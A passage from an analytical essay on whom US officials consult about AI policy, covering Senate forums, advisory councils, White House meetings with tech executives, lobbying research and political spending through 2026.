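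| Closed forums | The lawmakers who host them | Other guests, out of the public's hearing |
| Advisory seats | The president or the head of a department | Other members |
| Government posts | The president, sometimes with the Senate's consent | Colleagues, Congress and the courts |
| Private conversation | The two people talking | Usually nobody else |
| Political money | The donor | Rival donors, journalists and voters |

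### Testimony and closed forums

The best-known hearings on AI are the "Oversight of AI" series, which a Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) analysed their themes. The nine witnesses at the first three hearings were fairly evenly split. Five worked for technology companies, including Altman and Amodei, and the others were three scientists and a law professor. Amodei testified beside Bengio and the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, who both knew enough about machine learning to correct him.

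A committee can also choose witnesses who will mostly agree with one another. When Altman told senators in May 2025 that requiring approval before release would be disastrous, the other three witnesses were also technology executives. They had little reason to challenge him, though the senators could have.

Chuck Schumer, then the Senate's Democratic majority leader, thought traditional hearings were not enough. He and three other senators hosted nine private "AI Insight Forums" between September and December 2023, with 165 guests in all, according to Fortune (2023). More than 60 senators came to the first, on 13 September, to hear Musk, Altman, Huang, Zuckerberg, Bill Gates and others. *Private AI summit with senators, titans of tech garners controversy* reported that 14 of the 22 guests were chief executives. Only nine guests were running technology companies at the time, so the 14 must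 include former chief executives or the heads of other organisations. The only academic computer scientist was Deb Raji, a doctoral student at Berkeley who studies how to audit algorithms.

Some senators complained that the forum was held behind closed doors and that they could not speak or ask questions, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Taking Stock of the First AI Insight Forum*. The other guests, who included union leaders and civil rights advocates, could still disagree with the executives, but few could have challenged a technical claim.

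The eighth forum, on 6 December, dealt with "doomsday scenarios" and had a more suitable guest list. *US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker* (Miller, 2023) lists 17 guests. Four were university scientists, including Bengio and Russell, five came from companies, two were investors, and six came from unions, think tanks and other nonprofits. Apart from the four hosts, only two senators attended any of it, far fewer than had come to hear the famous executives.

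Schumer opened by giving each guest up to 30 seconds to state a probability of doom and a probability of hope. Russell said afterwards that the people who put doom at zero were almost exactly those with a financial interest in AI, and concluded that their interests were determining their beliefs. Their beliefs could also have led to their financial interests, because someone who thinks AI is harmless will be more willing to invest in it. Nobody published the individual answers, so outsiders can't check the pattern Russell described.

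### Seats on boards and councils

In April 2024 Alejandro Mayorkas, the secretary of homeland security, appointed 22 people to an AI Safety and Security Board to advise on the use of AI in essential services such as power and transport. Thirteen ran companies, among them Altman, Amodei, Huang and the heads of Delta Air Lines and Occidental Petroleum. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford was the only academic scientist. The executives had relevant experience, because companies run most of America's essential services. But few of them could have judged how a future AI model might fail. The Trump administration dismissed the members of the department's advisory committees in January 2025.

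The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology has the broader task of advising the White House on science as a whole. Trump named its first 13 members in March 2026. Taylor (2026), in *White House Announces PCAST Members*, found only one university scientist among them, John Martinis, a physicist who shared a Nobel Prize for work fundamental to quantum computing. Ten were current or former company leaders, including Huang and Zuckerberg. The remaining two were Marc Andreessen and David Friedberg, whom FedScoop described as a venture capitalist.

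In Trump's first term, eight of the council's 15 members were university scientists, two were chief executives, and the other five ran research or technology for their companies. Mervis (2026) reports in *Trump's New Science Panel Is Stuffed With High-Tech Billionaires* that two-thirds of the 30 members under President Biden belonged to the national academies of science, engineering and medicine. The new council can have up to 24 members. Even if Trump gave university scientists all 11 open seats, they would hold half the places, slightly less than in his first term.

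| Group | People counted | From companies | Investors | Academic scientists | Others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senate forum, 13 September 2023 | 22 | 12 | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| Senate forum on doomsday scenarios, 6 December 2023 | 17 | 5 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Homeland Security board, April 2024 | 22 | 13 | 0 | 1 | 8 |
| President's science council, March 2026 | 13 | 10 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| White House lunch, 29 September 2026 | 29 | 16 | 3 | 0 | 10 |

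Some people who changed jobs could fit in more than one column, and the count for the council leaves out its two co-chairs. The count also understates the members' scientific training. Lisa Su, who runs the chip company AMD, and Bob Mumgaard, who runs a fusion company, both have doctorates from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. But none of the 13 is known for research on whether people can keep control of advanced AI. Trump also left out the executives who have warned most loudly about losing that control. Musk and Altman were absent (Fortune, 2026), and so was Amodei. Choosing only reassuring executives gives a president a narrower range of views than choosing executives at random would.

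Presidents can also make executives look more like scientists. On 8 October Trump gave the National Medal of Science to Musk, Huang, Su and the Google co-founder Sergey Brin (Constantin, 2026, *Trump gives Musk, Huang, Su and Brin the National Medal of Science*). Three of the four already advised him. Goldman's novice could count a prize as evidence of expertise only if qualified people had awarded it.

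### An investor in the White House

An investor who takes a government post can help make decisions directly. David Sacks served as Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency from January 2025 while remaining a partner at his venture firm, Craft Ventures. He could do both because he was a special government employee, who may work for the government no more than 130 days a year, and because the White House granted him waivers from some conflict-of-interest rules. The job did not require Senate approval, so he had no confirmation hearing where senators could question his knowledge of AI or his investments.

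Sacks helped write the administration's AI plan of July 2025. That December, he also promoted an executive order against state AI laws, the kind of law that many venture capitalists had opposed in California. His views may have been sincere, and Trump may have hired him because they already agreed. Either way, a legislator who disagreed with Sacks had to argue with the White House as well as with an investor. Sacks had left the post by September 2026 but was still co-chair of the science council.

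His successor, Jay Clayton, is the director of national intelligence and a lawyer by training. Trump gave him the job in October and put him in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force, Duster (2026) reported in *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar*. The group has no statutory authority, according to Stan (2026) in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*. Two of its other three leaders came from the technology business: Scott Kupor, a former managing partner of Andreessen Horowitz, and Emil Michael, a former Uber executive.

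### Private conversations

The public usually learns about a private conversation from a participant, so it is hard to tell whether the conversation changed anyone's mind. Trump gave a rare direct account in October 2025, when he called off a planned deployment of federal agents to San Francisco. He wrote that friends, including Huang and Salesforce chief executive Marc Benioff, had asked him not to go ahead. Neither executive is an expert on policing, though both know the San Francisco area. Trump had also spoken to the city's mayor, so the executives may not have been decisive.

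Executives who warn about AI risk have had the same kind of access. In May 2023 Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, met Altman, Amodei and Hassabis in Downing Street, and the official account of the meeting mentioned "existential threats". Two weeks later he announced an international summit on AI safety. The timing suggests that the three men influenced him, but he could instead have been responding to Hinton, a scientist who had left Google at the start of May and begun warning about AI.

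In the last week of September 2026, several executives saw Trump more than once, which hardly any academic could expect to do. The heads of OpenAI, Nvidia, Meta, Google, Microsoft, AMD and SpaceX attended a state dinner for President Xi of China on 24 September, according to ABC News' *Top AI leaders to meet with Trump at White House* (2026). Amodei dined with Trump three days later.

### Trump calls Huang on stage

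On 14 September, two days after Amodei published his essay on slowing down, Trump phoned Huang during Huang's interview at the All-In podcast's conference in Los Angeles, and Huang put the call on speakerphone. Trump told the crowd that AI would not take over the world and that "the whole thing is a hoax" (Scribner, 2026, *Trump and Jensen Huang unite against AI doomers in surprise on-stage call*). He added that opposition to AI helped people who did not want America to succeed, possibly including China. Huang replied, "We're not going to let that happen, sir," and the crowd applauded (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump phoned Jensen Huang onstage at the All-In Summit*).

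Huang was more careful when he spoke about the subject separately. He praised Coxon's courage, thought companies should take whistleblowers seriously, and said that any company that felt out of control should pause or slow its work. He still maintained that predictions of the end of the world had no scientific basis. Unlike calling a warning a hoax, calling it unscientific doesn't imply that the people giving it are dishonest, only that they lack evidence. Someone who heard only the call could easily have missed how far Huang's position was from the president's.

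Disagreement was unlikely because Huang and two of the podcast's investor hosts, Sacks and Friedberg, sat on the president's science council. Huang also had an immediate financial reason to welcome the call, since Nvidia's shares fell 3.4 percent that day as investors worried about a slowdown, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang puts Trump on speakerphone while downplaying AI risks* (2026).

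Trump seems to have phoned Huang more for support than for advice. He made the call himself, after he had already rejected fears of extinction, and he didn't ask what Huang thought. The order of events therefore doesn't support the conclusion that Huang talked him out of worrying about AI. Huang may have influenced Trump in earlier conversations, and his agreement on stage probably made the president's position more credible to the audience.

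### Lunch at the White House

Trump and Mike Johnson, the speaker of the House of Representatives, invited technology leaders to lunch on 29 September to discuss AI. *Full list of attendees at White House AI lunch* (Isenstadt and Curi, 2026) lists 29 of the 31 confirmed guests. Ten were government officials, among them Vice President JD Vance and the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios. Sixteen were company executives, including Musk, Amodei, Zuckerberg and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI. The other three were the investors Sacks, Brad Gerstner and Chamath Palihapitiya. Huang sat on Trump's right and Musk on his left.

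None of the 29 was an academic scientist. Kratsios, the president's science adviser, studied politics at university and later worked for the investor Peter Thiel. But the president did hear a warning from someone who understood the technology. Amodei, one of the guests with research training, raised safety concerns during the talks, according to a chief executive who spoke to reporters (Stanciuc, 2026, *After AI lunch, Trump backs self-regulation and plans to rename AI*).

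Trump came out against new rules. He told reporters that he and the executives had signed a voluntary accord on internal and external reviews of AI, and that the companies understood "they have to self-police", according to *'We can't stifle it'* (Kinnard, 2026). He also said the companies would do more to win over towns that opposed data centres, for example by supporting local schools. Details of the accord were not available that day. External reviews resemble the first step in Amodei's plan, so the executives who warn about AI risk may have got part of what they wanted. How much would depend on who the reviewers were and whether they could publish their findings.

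Stanciuc (2026) mentions in *Elon Musk, Jeff Bezos and Mark Zuckerberg among 31 guests* that Hinton, Bengio and other researchers warned the same day of an "intelligence explosion", in which AI speeds up its own development. Hinton and Bengio, two of the most eminent scientists in the field, had to publish their concerns while three investors discussed AI with the president over lunch.

But Trump and Johnson had both made up their minds beforehand, so the contrast doesn't show that Trump rejected new rules because he listened to the wrong people. Johnson had called on companies to regulate themselves, and the day before the lunch he described fear of AI as a Chinese psychological operation. Gold (2026), in *AI panic clouds more Washington meetings*, predicted that the visiting executives were "more likely to be fêted than reprimanded". If officials choose guests who mostly share their views,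 the policy will match the guests' advice even when the advice had no effect. Amodei made his case to Trump at least twice in three days without persuading him to regulate.

### Deference, lobbying and bargaining

An official may do what an executive wants out of deference, because the executive seems to know best. The official may also be responding to lobbying, which includes meeting persistently and choosing skilfully which problems to discuss, or bargaining with the executive, with each offering something the other needs. The official treats the executive as an authority on AI only when deferring.

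For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) held 17 interviews in early 2024 with AI policy experts from universities, think tanks, advocacy groups and Congress about how companies influence American rules. They did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose AI. Experts named agenda-setting, or steering officials towards some questions and away from others, in 15 interviews. Direct advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners, came up in 13, and the companies' status in only seven.

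The people who mentioned status described something close to what psychologists call prestige bias. One said that elected officials wanted to be near "the cool tech CEO". Another said that executives who opposed regulation dismissed outside experts as old and out of date, and claimed that only the people who build AI understand it well enough to know there is nothing to fear. Hubinger and many of his colleagues build AI and are afraid of it, which weakens that argument.

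The interviews also show why deference and lobbying are hard to separate. A former congressional staffer recalled that witnesses from a cryptocurrency exchange, who had previously worked on cybercrime for the government, gave lawmakers useful information mixed with points that suited their employer. The same staffer said that companies like to argue about technical details because they know more about them, and compared opposing the companies to disputing the military's own statistics. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) similarly argues that lawmakers who recognise their ignorance turn for help to companies with a stake in the answer.

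The interview counts show which methods the experts thought of, not which ones worked. Officials may defer to company leaders more than observers notice or the officials would admit. Still, the ranking suggests that companies have relied more on access and on framing the discussion than on awe of their leaders. Most of the experts did not think that companies had already captured American AI policy, that is, turned it against the public interest. More of them feared weak rules than strict ones, and only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors. This is some evidence against the theory that executives warn of catastrophe to burden smaller rivals.

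Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) were more alarmed in *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*. They searched news articles about major AI events for signs of corporate influence and identified 27 patterns, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight*. Because they were looking for influence, their results can show which methods companies use but not how often officials resist them.

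Nvidia bargained with Trump over its chip sales to China. In August 2025, Trump said he had asked Huang for 20 percent of the revenue from certain chips in return for export licences, and that Huang had talked him down to 15. The deal did not require anyone to trust Huang's judgment on national security.

Bargaining also explains much of the guest list for the September lunch. The administration wanted companies to accept outside reviews and make data centres more popular, and without a new law it needed their agreement. Hinton knows more about neural networks than almost anyone who was there, but he could not have opened Google's models to reviewers.

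This explanation fits the three investors less well, because they had no models to open or chips to sell. Sacks had run the administration's AI policy, and he and Palihapitiya had hosted a fundraiser for Trump in 2024, so they may have been invited for their experience and political loyalty. The science council is better evidence of deference than the lunch, because its members are there to give advice. If Trump had wanted only the companies' cooperation, he could have kept the scientists on the council and met the executives separately.

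### Political money

Musk spent more than \$250 million to help elect Trump in 2024. For the 2026 elections, investors and companies set up political committees devoted to AI. Leading the Future, which favours light regulation, began in August 2025 with more than \$100 million in pledges. Its backers included Andreessen Horowitz and Brockman. Anthropic gave \$20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who want stronger safeguards.

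Donors can influence officials before they spend anything. One of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed said many elected officials took Andreessen Horowitz's 2023 promise to fund "like-minded candidates" as opposition to any regulation of general-purpose AI. A legislator who changes position after such a promise may still think Andreessen is wrong about AI. Political committees can also campaign without giving voters an argument about technology to judge. In 2024 the cryptocurrency industry's committee spent about \$10 million on advertisements against Katie Porter, a candidate for the Senate in California, and the advertisements did not mention cryptocurrency.

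Money did not make technology leaders popular. Democrats won sweeping victories in November 2026, and three days after the vote, *White House cancels tech panel including Zuckerberg and Huang* (Rowe, 2026) linked the panel's cancellation to "anti-AI midterm results". Voters had many other reasons to choose Democrats, so the elections were not a referendum on AI. But the cancellation suggests that officials also consider how associating with executives looks, and that an executive can lose access without saying anything new.

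### Advice from scientists

Governments can choose advisers in other ways. They commissioned the International AI Safety Report after the summit that Sunak hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Bengio leads the report, and more than 100 experts contribute to it. About 30 countries and several international bodies nominated the panel that advises them. Companies can comment on drafts, but the writers decide what to include. The writers have to cite evidence and describe disagreements, so a reader can check a claim without trusting the person who made it.

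This process is slow. OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024, after the writers had finished the first full report, and Bengio had to add a note about the model before publication the following month. Altman had known about it earlier. The writers also cannot make companies do anything, and they do not recommend policies. An official who wants to know what a laboratory is about to release, or whether it will accept an inspector, still has to ask someone who works there.

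The scientists do not always support the executives who warn about AI risk, and their 2026 edition partly supported Huang's view of current systems. The United States was not among the countries that backed that edition in February, the month before Trump named his science council.
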